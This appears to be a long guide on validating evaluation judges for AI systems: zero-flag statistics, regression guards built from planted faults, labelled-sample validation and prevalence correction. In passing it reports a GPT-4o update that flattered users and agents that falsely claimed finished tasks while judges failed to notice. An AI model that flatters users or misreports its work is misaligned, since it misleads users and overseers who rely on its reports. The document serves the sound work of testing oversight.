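# Testing whether an evaluation judge would catch a regression that has not happened yet

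## Why a judge that reports no failures has not been tested

An evaluation judge is whatever gives the verdict on an AI system's output, such as a written rule, a suite of automatic tests or a second language model with grading instructions. Companies rely on judges because nobody can read everything a deployed system writes, and they rely on them most after changing the model, prompt, data or tools. A regression is a fall in quality after such a change. The verdicts usually feed a gate, which is a rule for acting on them, such as "block the release if the judge flags more than 2% of outputs".

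Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that answers questions about orders and refunds. The team runs its judge over a sample of 500 answers, and the judge passes all of them. Perhaps the assistant and the judge both work well. Or perhaps the assistant gets the refund terms wrong in one answer out of five, and the judge passes everything because an update broke its prompt or because it never receives the refund policy. Either way, the team sees 500 passes and the assistant clears the gate. A larger sample won't distinguish the two cases, because a judge that passes everything will pass the next 5,000 answers too.

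### The four counts

To find out how good a judge is, someone has to establish independently which outputs are faulty. Say that trusted reviewers label 500 answers from another week and find 20 faulty ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Judge passes | 5 | 468 | 473 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are faulty, here 20 of 500, or 4%. Sensitivity (called recall in machine learning) is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags, here 12 of 480, or 2.5%. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

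The team knows only that the judge passed all 500 outputs and flagged none. Finding out how many of them were faulty requires labels, which get expensive when faults are rare. If the assistant made no mistakes that week, the team could not measure the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty outputs it flags) even with labels, because it would be zero divided by zero.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is a poor substitute. The judge in the table gets 483 of 500 right, or 96.6%, while a judge that reports no failures would get 480 right, or 96%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a similar pattern. A research group at the National University of Singapore had 14 language models grade feedback that the same models had written on 366 buggy high-school Python programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect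 feedback.

Some judges are not much better than chance at detecting failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell when agents falsely claimed to have finished a task on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No configuration scored above 0.65. Giving the best judge the full task specification changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632, so missing information did not explain the poor result. These judges, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are at least a year old, and current models may well do better, but the fact that a judge has reported no failures is not evidence that it does.

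A capable judge can also report no failures because of the software around it. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a judge of agents' individual steps that received packets in which the step to be judged was blank. The judge reasonably abstained, but the answer format had no category for defective input, so the abstentions went into the results as "no error flagged". When the judge later received fuller packets, it flagged some of the same steps.

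### What zero flags in 500 rules out

A run without flags does carry some information, because it limits how often the judge is likely to flag outputs of this kind. If the judge flags a share *q* of them, the chance of seeing no flag in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very nearly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So zero events in *n* trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate of the event, or 0.6% for 500 outputs without a flag. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this rule to the statistician Hanley and recommends it, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. The rule assumes independence, so 500 answers to the same ten questions would support a much weaker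 claim.

It is easy to read this as "at most 0.6% of the answers are faulty". But the event that did not occur is a flag, so the bound is on the flag rate, and the flag rate mixes three quantities:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

If the whole sum is at most 0.6%, then prevalence times sensitivity is at most 0.6% too, and the ceiling on prevalence is 0.6% divided by the sensitivity:

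| Sensitivity of the judge | Highest prevalence compatible with the bound |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 0.6% or less | no limit |

The clean run is consistent with up to about one faulty answer in 40 if the judge is as weak as the Singapore ones, and with any fault rate if the judge catches nothing. Medicine has the same problem with drug side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool trial results, tells reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. The 3/*n* rule accounts only for the number of patients.

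If most of the 500 answers are sound, the clean run does show that the judge rarely raises false alarms. That is useful, and in a mature product it may be what the team has been working towards. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 language-model judges in production at MagicSchool, an educational AI company. Real failures had become so rare there that a false-alarm rate of even 1% produced far more false alarms than real failures and overwhelmed the analysts, and the team reconfigured the judges to flag answers less often. But on ordinary traffic, a judge that has become more precise looks just like one that has stopped working, so MagicSchool kept a pool of egregious failures to check that the reconfigured judges still caught severe cases.

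### Regression guards

MagicSchool's pool is one example of the general remedy, which is to give the judge an output that should fail. A regression guard is a stored case with a known correct verdict, rerun to check that the judge still flags what it should. The case is usually a constructed failure, meaning an output that somebody made faulty on purpose. The shop's team could take a correct answer, change the refund period from 30 days to 90, label the result "faulty" and run the judge on it whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. A working judge would flag the altered answer and a broken one would pass it, so the team could tell them apart. A single flag shows little more than that the judge can catch this fault in this wording.

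The check matters for every kind of judge, including ordinary test suites. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) notes that "a suite that passes everything looks exactly like a correct system," and describes running sixteen deliberately broken programs through a suite before trusting its numbers. MPT Solutions' *Your LLM Judge Needs a Test Suite* describes stored cases for a model that grades students' work. Each case contains a question, one student's answer and the verdict a trustworthy grader must return. The post says to rerun these cases because a judge can change even when its owner has changed nothing, for example when the provider quietly updates the model.

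Breaking the whole system is another way to produce the failures. OpenAI's *Evaluations Example*, a tutorial for developers, has one model summarise ten batches of phone notifications and a second model grade the summaries. The tutorial then simulates a developer making the prompt worse by asking for longer summaries than necessary, and it reports a much lower score without giving the figure. This is an easy test of the judge because the grading instructions ask for "concise and snappy" summaries, so the judge has already been told to check for the planted fault.

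"Regression guard" is not a standard term. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses "planted defects" for single errors inserted into 120 clean responses. Laboratory scientists use "positive control" for a sample that must test positive if the assay works. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production agent system, uses the term "sabotage validation". The "non-regression guard" in *ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining business agents, has a different meaning. It sets a minimum pass rate for the system itself, which a revised version must meet in every category of task.

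An ordinary regression test checks the system, not the judge. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which experts turn each production failure into a reproducible case, keep it permanently after the fix, and never drop it just to get a release through. The system produces a fresh output each time, which should pass. A guard on the judge instead reuses the same bad output, which the judge should flag. One incident can supply both tests, since the customer's question can go into the system's tests and the assistant's wrong answer into the judge's. Having only the system's tests is risky when a judge scores them, because a judge that no longer flags anything will pass every one.

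### Two older statements of the argument

Drug regulators addressed this problem decades ago. Some trials test whether a new drug is no worse than a standard one by more than a fixed margin, so finding "no difference" counts as success. But two treatments also look alike if neither worked in the trial. Under the guideline ICH E10, published in the United States as the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), such a trial therefore needs assay sensitivity, defined as "the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective ...". Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but a trial that finds none needs other evidence that earlier trials of similar design regularly told effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that this trial was run well enough to do the same. Evidence from earlier trials is often missing for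 depression, anxiety and several other conditions, because even effective drugs do not regularly outperform placebo.

The counterpart for a judge is a record of catching known failures, and assurance that it still runs with the same prompt and complete inputs. The FDA guideline also notes that sloppy work in a trial hides differences between treatments. This hurts a sponsor trying to show a difference but can help one trying to show there is none, who therefore has less reason to prevent it. A team that wants to ship likewise has less reason to fix its judge, because any defect that makes the judge report fewer failures also makes the release look safer.

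Some recent tools for testing AI agents partly address this problem. *AgentAssay* (2026) compares pass rates before and after a change, and it returns "pass" only if the test had enough statistical power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a drop that matters. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". This protects against small samples but not against a judge that passes everything, because the calculation relies on the judge's recorded passes and failures, and enough passes from such a judge will meet the requirement.

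The other statement comes from software testing. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, start from the test Assert(True), which checks that true is true. It runs on every version of a program and can never fail. Attached to code that no other test exercises, an equally empty check even improves the coverage figures. To exclude such tests they define a hardening test for a version *R* of a program by two conditions:

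1. The test passes on *R*.
2. There is at least one possible next version *R′* on which the test fails, and on which it ought to fail.

A catching test fails on the current version, and it is a strong catching test if that failure is correct. A hardening test becomes a catching test when a regression arrives. Until then, its value depends on whether it would fail on a version with a regression, and the way to establish this is to produce such a version, *R′*. Meta's tool ACH does this with mutants, which are copies of the program with a deliberate bug, and proposes a new test only if it detects a mutant that every existing test misses. A judge can be tested in the same way with a constructed failure. Without one, a judge that has never flagged anything may be equivalent to Assert(True), a test that always passes.

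Harman and colleagues also argue that nobody can measure a test's recall directly, because that would require knowing the correct behaviour in every case. They suggest estimating it either by sampling possible faults with mutants or by counting the faults that reach production, which gives a lower bound on the number missed. For a judge, mutants correspond to constructed failures, and faults that reach production correspond to natural failures, which a system produces in ordinary use or testing.

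### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

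OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evaluations that the update had passed. Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, based on their thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not become part of that process. Some expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway based on the user data.

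The A/B test was poorly suited to catch the problem because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks a new training signal built from the same kind of ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, contributed to the problem. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it could have built a guard for the offline tests by writing deliberately fawning replies and scoring them with its existing evaluations. This would probably have shown that none of the evaluations reacted to fawning.

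Testing a judge against a regression that has not happened yet depends on somebody thinking of the fault beforehand, and the evidence that people can do this is discouraging. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports a team's review of whether its audit could have caught its first 15 incidents before they happened. The audit would have missed 13 and given only partial warning of the other two. In 12 of the 15, the cause lay in a dimension that the audit did not cover. The guards that the team added afterwards are at least half effective at blocking a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. These figures come from one system, and the team scored itself.

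## Validating a judge on real outputs

Regression guards cover only the faults that somebody thought of. The other way to test a judge, called population-based validation, is to hand-label a sample of the system's real outputs and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. This doesn't require anyone to anticipate the faults, but the system must already have failed often enough to provide examples.

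### Drawing and labelling the sample

The shop's team must first decide which outputs the result should describe, for example every answer the assistant gave last month. It then picks answers from that list at random, giving each the same chance of selection. People who know the refund policy label each picked answer faulty or sound without seeing the judge's verdict. After the labeling is done, the team compares the labels with the verdicts and fills in the four counts.

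Hiding the judge's verdict from labellers matters because many answers are borderline, and labellers who see the verdict tend to agree with it. This makes both of the judge's error rates look lower than they are. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of models that recommend products from a catalogue, lists this as a limitation because its labelling form displayed the verdict.

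The labellers also have to be good at spotting faults. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used machine-written news summaries that both crowdworkers and developers of summarisation systems had rated from 1 to 5. They treated the developers' ratings as correct and counted 3 or lower as unacceptable. The crowdworkers found only 17% to 30% of the unacceptable summaries, depending on the quality being rated. In *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, advise most companies to have a single expert in the product's domain make the final decision on quality.

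When faults are rare, even a small rate of labelling mistakes can make a judge's sensitivity look much lower than it is. Suppose 30 of 3,000 answers are faulty, and the labellers catch all of them but also mark 1% of the sound answers as faulty. That adds about 30 wrong labels, so half of the answers labelled faulty are really sound. A perfect judge would flag only the 30 real faults and appear to have a sensitivity of 50%. A second person should therefore check every "faulty" label, again without seeing the judge's verdict.

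Labels used to build the judge can't also be used to test it. A team that rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the labels on 100 answers has fitted the prompt to those answers. Husain and Shankar suggest using 10–20% of the labels as examples in the prompt, 40–45% for finding and fixing disagreements, and the rest for one final test.

The result should be reported with an interval. In the shop's labelled week, the judge flagged 15 of 20 faulty answers and 12 of 480 sound ones. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% range of 53% to 89% for the sensitivity and 1.4% to 4.3% for the false-alarm rate. So 500 labels are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well, but the judge could still be missing anywhere from one fault in nine to almost half of them.

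### What it costs to find enough failures

The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it rests on 20 answers. To collect *k* failures by random sampling, a team has to label about *k*/*p* answers, where *p* is the prevalence of failures. Thirty failures take about 750 labels at a prevalence of 4%, 3,000 at 1% and 30,000 at 0.1%. At one minute per answer, 3,000 labels take 50 hours, and the sample could by chance contain only 20 failures.

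Thirty failures also give only a rough estimate of a judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 24 of them, the 95% interval runs from 63% to 90%. *AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 failing examples in the tuning set and as many again in the final test, for every type of failure that has its own judge. If a type of failure occurs in 1% of outputs, a team would need to label 6,000 to 10,000 random outputs to find that many, so in practice it will have to look for failures in a more targeted way.

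### Why the passes need labels too

A team validating a judge needs to read answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. In the shop's labelled week, the judge flagged 27 of the 500 answers, and these included 15 of the 20 faults. The other five faults were among the 473 answers it passed. A team that read only the flagged answers would know of 15 faults, all of them flagged, and would wrongly conclude that the judge catches everything.

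Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination. Most of the cases the test missed are then never found, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

Li and colleagues were interested in poor texts because these become rarer, and more valuable to developers, as models improve. The table shows how well GPT-4 identified the summaries that developers had rated unacceptable, which gives an idea of how much a team could overlook. Precision is the share of GPT-4's flags that were correct.

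| Quality rated | Share of summaries unacceptable | GPT-4's sensitivity | GPT-4's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 48% | 79% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 69% | 44% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 71% | 65% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 43% | 52% |

A developer who read only the summaries flagged as incoherent would have found most of the flags justified but missed half of the incoherent summaries. The study did not vary the share of poor texts while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show that rarity itself makes a judge worse. GPT-4 missed a larger share of the common coherence faults than of the much rarer consistency faults. The model and the summaries are also old, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges.

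A cheaper design that avoids the bias is to label a larger share of the suspicious outputs and a smaller share of the rest, and then weight the results. Say that the assistant gave 20,000 answers last month, of which 200 were faulty. The team puts 2,000 answers in a "suspicious" group because the customer complained, asked again or had an unusually long conversation. It labels 600 of these and 900 of the other 18,000:

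| | Answers | Labelled | Faulty answers found | Flagged by the judge | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 600 | 42 | 36 | 3.33 |
| Rest | 18,000 | 900 | 3 | 1 | 20 |

The 1,500 labels yield 45 faulty answers, where a simple random sample of that size would yield about 15. The judge caught 37 of the 45, which gives an unweighted sensitivity of 82%. But each faulty answer in the suspicious group represents 3.33 answers, and each one in the rest represents 20. The weighted estimate is (36 × 3.33 + 1 × 20) / (42 × 3.33 + 3 × 20), or 140/200, which is 70%. The unweighted figure is too high because the judge does better on faults that are easy to suspect.

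The design works well only if the suspicious group contains most of the faults, and the team can't know that without labelling some of the other outputs. If the judge had caught one more of the three faulty answers outside that group, the estimate would have risen from 70% to 80%. *AI Evals* notes that user feedback misses problems users don't report and that a classifier favours problems it can already detect. It advises keeping some random outputs in every batch.

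### Correcting the judge's flag rate

A team that has measured the judge's two error rates can use them to estimate the prevalence of faults in outputs that nobody has labelled. Call the prevalence π, the sensitivity *s*, the false-alarm rate *a* and the flag rate *f*. In these symbols, the previous section's formula for the flag rate is

*f* = π*s* + (1 − π)*a* = *a* + π(*s* − *a*)

Subtracting *a* and dividing by *s* − *a* gives

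π = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The estimator requires *s* to be larger than *a*, meaning that the judge flags faulty outputs more often than sound ones.

The shop's judge has *s* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.025. If it flags 800 of 10,000 new answers, or 8%, the corrected prevalence is (0.08 − 0.025) / (0.75 − 0.025), or 7.6%. The correction is small here, but at a true prevalence of 1% the same judge would flag 3.2% of answers, about three times the true rate, and most of those flags would be false alarms.

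The estimate inherits the uncertainty of the error rates. For *n* new verdicts, and error rates measured on *m*₁ faulty and *m*₀ sound outputs, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues derive is, in the present notation,

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − π)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ ] / (*s* − *a*)²

With 10,000 new verdicts and the shop's 20 faulty and 480 sound labels, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 10%. The old labels contribute 93% of the variance, so running the judge on another 100,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval.

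The formula can also return an impossible, negative prevalence, which happens whenever the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and set the estimate to zero when the rate of positive verdicts fell below 3.2%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

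In the extreme case, the judge flags nothing (*f* = 0) and the shop's formula gives −3.4%. Rounding that up to zero would mean declaring the assistant faultless. If fresh labels show that the judge now catches no faults and raises no false alarms, *s* and *a* are both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) make this point in *Catching One in Five* about an ordering agent whose gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them.

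Old error rates can still provide a warning here. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% should flag about 12 of 500 sound answers, and the chance that it flags none is about three in a million. If the shop's judge passes 500 answers in a row, the judge itself has most likely changed.

For detecting regressions, the most important question is whether error rates measured before an update still apply after it. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of faulty outputs changes. But the judge must catch the same share of faulty outputs and pass the same share of sound ones as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a case in which these shares differed between two models. Fiedler had judges grade both models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, *s*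 − *a* was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

The correction divides by this difference, so a small mismatch in the error rates becomes a large error in the result. In Fiedler's case study, applying one model's error rates to both models could rank the better model as worse with high confidence. An update to the shop's assistant also replaces one model with another, so the team should label some of the new version's outputs before trusting a corrected figure for them.

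### Thirteen checks in a live system

*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) tests a set of automatic checks against what happened to real outputs. The outputs come from an agent that builds interactive artifacts from users' written requests. An image-based judge scores each build and can trigger a retry. Separately, static checks inspect the source code, and runtime checks load the build in a browser and probe it. The operators wanted to know which of 13 checks were good enough to block a release.

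Xu called a build broken if it failed the judge or if a user reported that it didn't work. A build was acceptable if it passed the judge, was published and drew no complaint. Xu tested the runtime checks on 235 broken and 315 acceptable builds, and the static checks on 175 of each. For each check, Xu calculated *J*, the share of broken builds flagged minus the share of acceptable builds flagged, which is the *s* − *a* in the Rogan-Gladen formula. A check that flags at random has a *J* of zero.

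| Check | Broken builds flagged | Acceptable builds flagged | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| script-error | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | +0.220 |
| engine-metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | +0.166 |
| version-pinning | 29 of 175 | 15 of 175 | +0.080 |
| control-reachability | 12 of 235 | 9 of 315 | +0.022 |
| manifest-presence | 171 of 175 | 168 of 175 | +0.017 |
| error-hook-order | 170 of 175 | 168 of 175 | +0.011 |
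| document-language | 0 of 175 | 0 of 175 | 0 |
| blank-frame A | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |
| blank-frame B | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |
| editable-schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.006 |
| import-order | 18 of 175 | 21 of 175 | −0.017 |
| interaction-smoke | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | −0.019 |
| manifest-DOM | 0 of 175 | 5 of 175 | −0.029 |

If all thirteen checks were useless, independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false finding about half the time. Xu therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Only script-error and engine-metadata remained significant. Version-pinning and manifest-DOM showed weak signs of a difference, but neither was significant after the correction. The differences for the other nine were indistinguishable from zero. Three of those nine checks flagged nearly every build, broken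 or not, and three never flagged anything.

Even script-error, the best of the 13, caught only about a quarter of the broken builds. If 10% of builds were broken, it would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

Two of the checks that never fired, blank-frame A and B, are meant to detect blank screens, so it is easy to test whether they should have fired. People looked at screenshots of 239 builds and labelled 90 of them blank. The detector flagged none of the 90, so its sensitivity is at most 3.3% with 95% confidence. It samples a sparse grid of points and reports a blank frame only if nearly all of them have the same colour. Adjusting the threshold would not fix it, because it roughly measures average brightness, which hardly separates blank builds from acceptable ones. The best brightness threshold catches 84% of blank builds but also flags 66% of acceptable ones.

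Xu also found that the runtime checks the system skipped were almost all on broken builds. Across four runs, it skipped them on 144 of 895 broken builds and only one of 972 acceptable ones, each time because it had classified the build as unsafe to probe, and it recorded every skip as a pass. A check that needs a running build could therefore catch at most about 84% of the broken builds, however good its logic. This is the reverse of verification bias, in which the test result is known and the label is missing. Xu's remedy is to record "did not run" separately from "ran and found nothing".

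The main weakness of the study is that its labels come partly from the deployment's own judge. If the judge passed a broken build and the user left without complaining, the build was labelled acceptable. A check that correctly flagged the build was then scored as raising a false alarm, while a check that missed it was not penalised. The values of *J* therefore partly measure agreement with the judge, and could be too low for the checks that catch the most failures the judge misses. The result for blank screens does not have this problem because people supplied the labels, although Xu reports no labelling protocol, number of raters or measure of their agreement.

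The sample is also a convenience sample from one deployment over a short period. Builds from the end of that period had less time to receive complaints, retries may have put several builds from one request into the sample, and the four runs may overlap. The exact rates probably won't carry over to other systems, but the zeros and the skips are harder to dismiss.

A check with a low *J* may still detect the fault it is named after, even perfectly, if that fault has little to do with whether users get a working build. As Xu acknowledges, settling this for the other checks would take planted faults or labels for each specific fault. Real outcomes are still needed to test whether a check helps with the failures users meet, because a planted fault only shows whether the check can react at all.

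### Faults that nobody listed

Real outputs contain the system's faults in their actual proportions, which affect the judge's overall sensitivity. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong refund terms but only 20% of answers that ignore half of the customer's question. If four in five faults are wrong refund terms, its sensitivity is 76%. With the proportions reversed, it is 34%. A team that builds its own failing cases chooses the proportions itself, usually without knowing the real ones. *AI Evals* similarly notes that artificial test data can't show how common a failure is in production.

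Real outputs also contain faults that nobody would have put on a list. Husain and Shankar's method for finding them, which they call error analysis, starts without a detailed rubric because reviewers who work through a checklist tend to overlook whatever is not on it:

1. Gather about 100 varied traces, which are complete records of an interaction, including any searches and tool calls.
2. Have an expert read at least 30 of them without help from a model, writing free notes on whatever looks wrong.
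3. Group the notes into types of failure and count each type.
4. Keep reading, now with a model suggesting similar cases, until new traces stop revealing new types.

The team should decide which judges to build only after this reading. The guide advises, "Write evaluators for errors you discover, not errors you imagine," because language models can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict. It presents this as opinion drawn from practice and offers no experiment comparing it with the alternative. The advice is consistent with the record of the production agent in the previous section, whose audit would have missed 13 of its first 15 incidents. However, the rule for when to stop reading is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. A failure that affects 1% of outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces.

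Reading outputs can also change the reader's idea of what a fault is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, writes automatic checks for each criterion and asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad. The supplied task was to extract entity names from 100 tweets.

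The participants' criteria drifted. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

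Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully settle the criteria before judging some outputs. Their study had nine people work on one task for about an hour, which is weak evidence for such a general claim, and a criterion such as "states the correct refund period" probably drifts much less than "is helpful". But if the labellers' standard changed halfway through the sample, some of the judge's apparent errors are really inconsistencies in the labels. The team should settle the criteria on a first batch, relabel that batch, and calculate the judge's error rates only from labels that follow the final version. It should also revisit the stored verdicts of its regression guards, since these may follow the old standard.

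Error analysis is less useful for a fault that the system does not have yet. Reading GPT-4o's replies from before the April 2025 update could not have shown how strongly the updated version would flatter its users. *AI Evals* does accept artificial data for known failures that rarely occur in real traffic, and it allows a team to write the evaluator early when the requirement is already clear, such as never mentioning competitors.

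## How failing cases are built

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* gives a small example of how to build failing cases. Idil Gozel had a suite of automatic checks for testing whether models' solutions to four small Python tasks were correct, and the models never saw the suite. She ran sixteen broken programs through it. Some returned precomputed answers, some suppressed errors and others made mistakes at boundaries. The suite accepted the correct reference solutions and rejected fifteen of the sixteen broken programs.

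The program that got through sorted the caller's list in place, which changes data belonging to another part of the software. The suite checked for this, but it used a list that was already sorted, so sorting it again changed nothing. Gozel recorded the miss and kept the program in the set. The exercise also showed that, for one task, only the tests visible to the models covered error handling, so Gozel repaired the hidden suite and reran the broken programs.

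Gozel also looked for the opposite fault, a check that demands something the task never asked for, by trying to trace every hidden check to a sentence in the task's specification. Two checks with no such sentence stayed in the suite during the main runs, including the one against changing the caller's list. The sixteenth program therefore broke no stated rule, and its "faulty" label is debatable.

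### From a list of fears to three failing answers

The shop's team can test its judge in the same way. It starts by listing the regressions it fears from the next update:

1. The assistant states the wrong refund terms.
2. It leaves out a condition.
3. It promises something the shop doesn't offer.
4. It stops receiving the refund policy and answers without it.
5. The order system returns wrong data, and the assistant passes it on.

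The team then takes a real answer that a reviewer has compared with the policy and found correct:

> Your headphones arrived on 3 May, so you can return them until 2 June (30 days) if they are unused. You pay the return postage, and we refund your card within five working days of receiving them.

One edit for each of the first three fears gives three constructed failures:

| Feared regression | Edit | Expected verdict |
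|---|---|---|
| Wrong terms | "2 June (30 days)" becomes "1 August (90 days)" | Faulty: the policy allows 30 days |
| Missing condition | Delete "if they are unused" | Faulty: the policy excludes used items |
| Invented promise | "You pay the return postage" becomes "We pay the return postage" | Faulty: the policy charges the customer |

The first edit has to change both the date and the number of days. Otherwise the answer contradicts itself, and a judge could flag it by checking the arithmetic without reading the policy. The guard would then keep passing even if the judge no longer received the policy. The expected verdict includes a reason because a judge that flags the third answer for its tone has not caught the invented promise.

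These guards cover the first three fears, with one wording for each. They don't test whether the judge catches rude replies, because nobody put rudeness on the list. For the fourth and fifth fears, the team can't produce convincing cases by editing an answer, because it doesn't know what the assistant would write without its policy or with wrong order data. It has to run the assistant under those conditions and collect the answers.

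### Five construction methods

| Method | Input | Operation | Source of the label | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a past failure | The record of an incident | Store it and run the judge on it again | The people who investigated the incident | It covers one input, often one the judge's developers have already tuned for |
| Edit a good output | An answer believed to be correct | Change or delete one thing | The edit | The original has other faults, or the edit is too trivial to matter |
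| Have a model write a flawed version | A question, usually with a good answer | Ask for a particular fault | The request, plus a check that the model complied | The model refuses, misses the target or changes the style as well |
| Degrade the system | A working system and a set of inputs | Weaken or remove a component and collect new outputs | Somebody who reads each output | Many of the outputs are still sound |
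| Inject a fault into a simulated environment | A task the system can complete | Make one step go wrong and run the task again | A log of the fault, plus a check of the result | The system recovers, or the fault never affects it |

Replaying a past failure is simple when the judge reads only a finished answer. The team stores the question, the policy in force at the time, the bad answer and the correct verdict. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system for improving small models in production, sets a useful standard for these records. Each failure needs confirmed incorrect behaviour, a corrected output and enough information to evaluate it again, and the set must cover at least three categories of failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes freezing a small set of core tasks and past failures and rerunning it after any change of model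 or prompt template, or any major update to the documents.

A team with few incidents of its own can use incidents from other organisations. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collects 50 labelled production failures, 36 of them from public records such as regulatory filings and company postmortems. The other 14 are composites based on anonymised failures at companies, so they are closer to constructed cases.

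Past failures of agents are harder to replay because they can involve many model and tool calls, and a second run rarely takes the same course. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the result of every call, then replays those results while running selected parts live with new code. The paper covers six incidents, including one in which an agent mistook an order number for the refund amount. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. With a simpler method that replayed every recorded result, the tests failed on both versions because the repaired code never ran. A test that guards a judge can have the same flaw if it reads a saved verdict instead of calling the judge.

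Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests together and simulated the models, so their results show only that the mechanism works. To measure how much a single recording covers, they made 192 small changes to the repaired code. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of them.

The label for a past failure has to come from an investigation, because current behaviour may be wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines tools that write tests for a code change on the assumption that the change is correct. When the change was faulty, the generated tests enforced 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, so those tests would fail once somebody fixed the code. A team would make the same mistake if it saved its judge's current verdicts as the correct ones.

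Editing a good output gives more control over which fault the judge has to find. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors of different types in good answers and counted how often a judge lowered its score. In long-form answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its score for 83 of 91 coherence errors but only 18 of 100 spelling errors. That model is long out of date, but the contrast shows why a team needs separate cases for each type of fault. The team also needs to decide which types matter, because a judge that misses spelling errors is acceptable if nobody on the team minds them.

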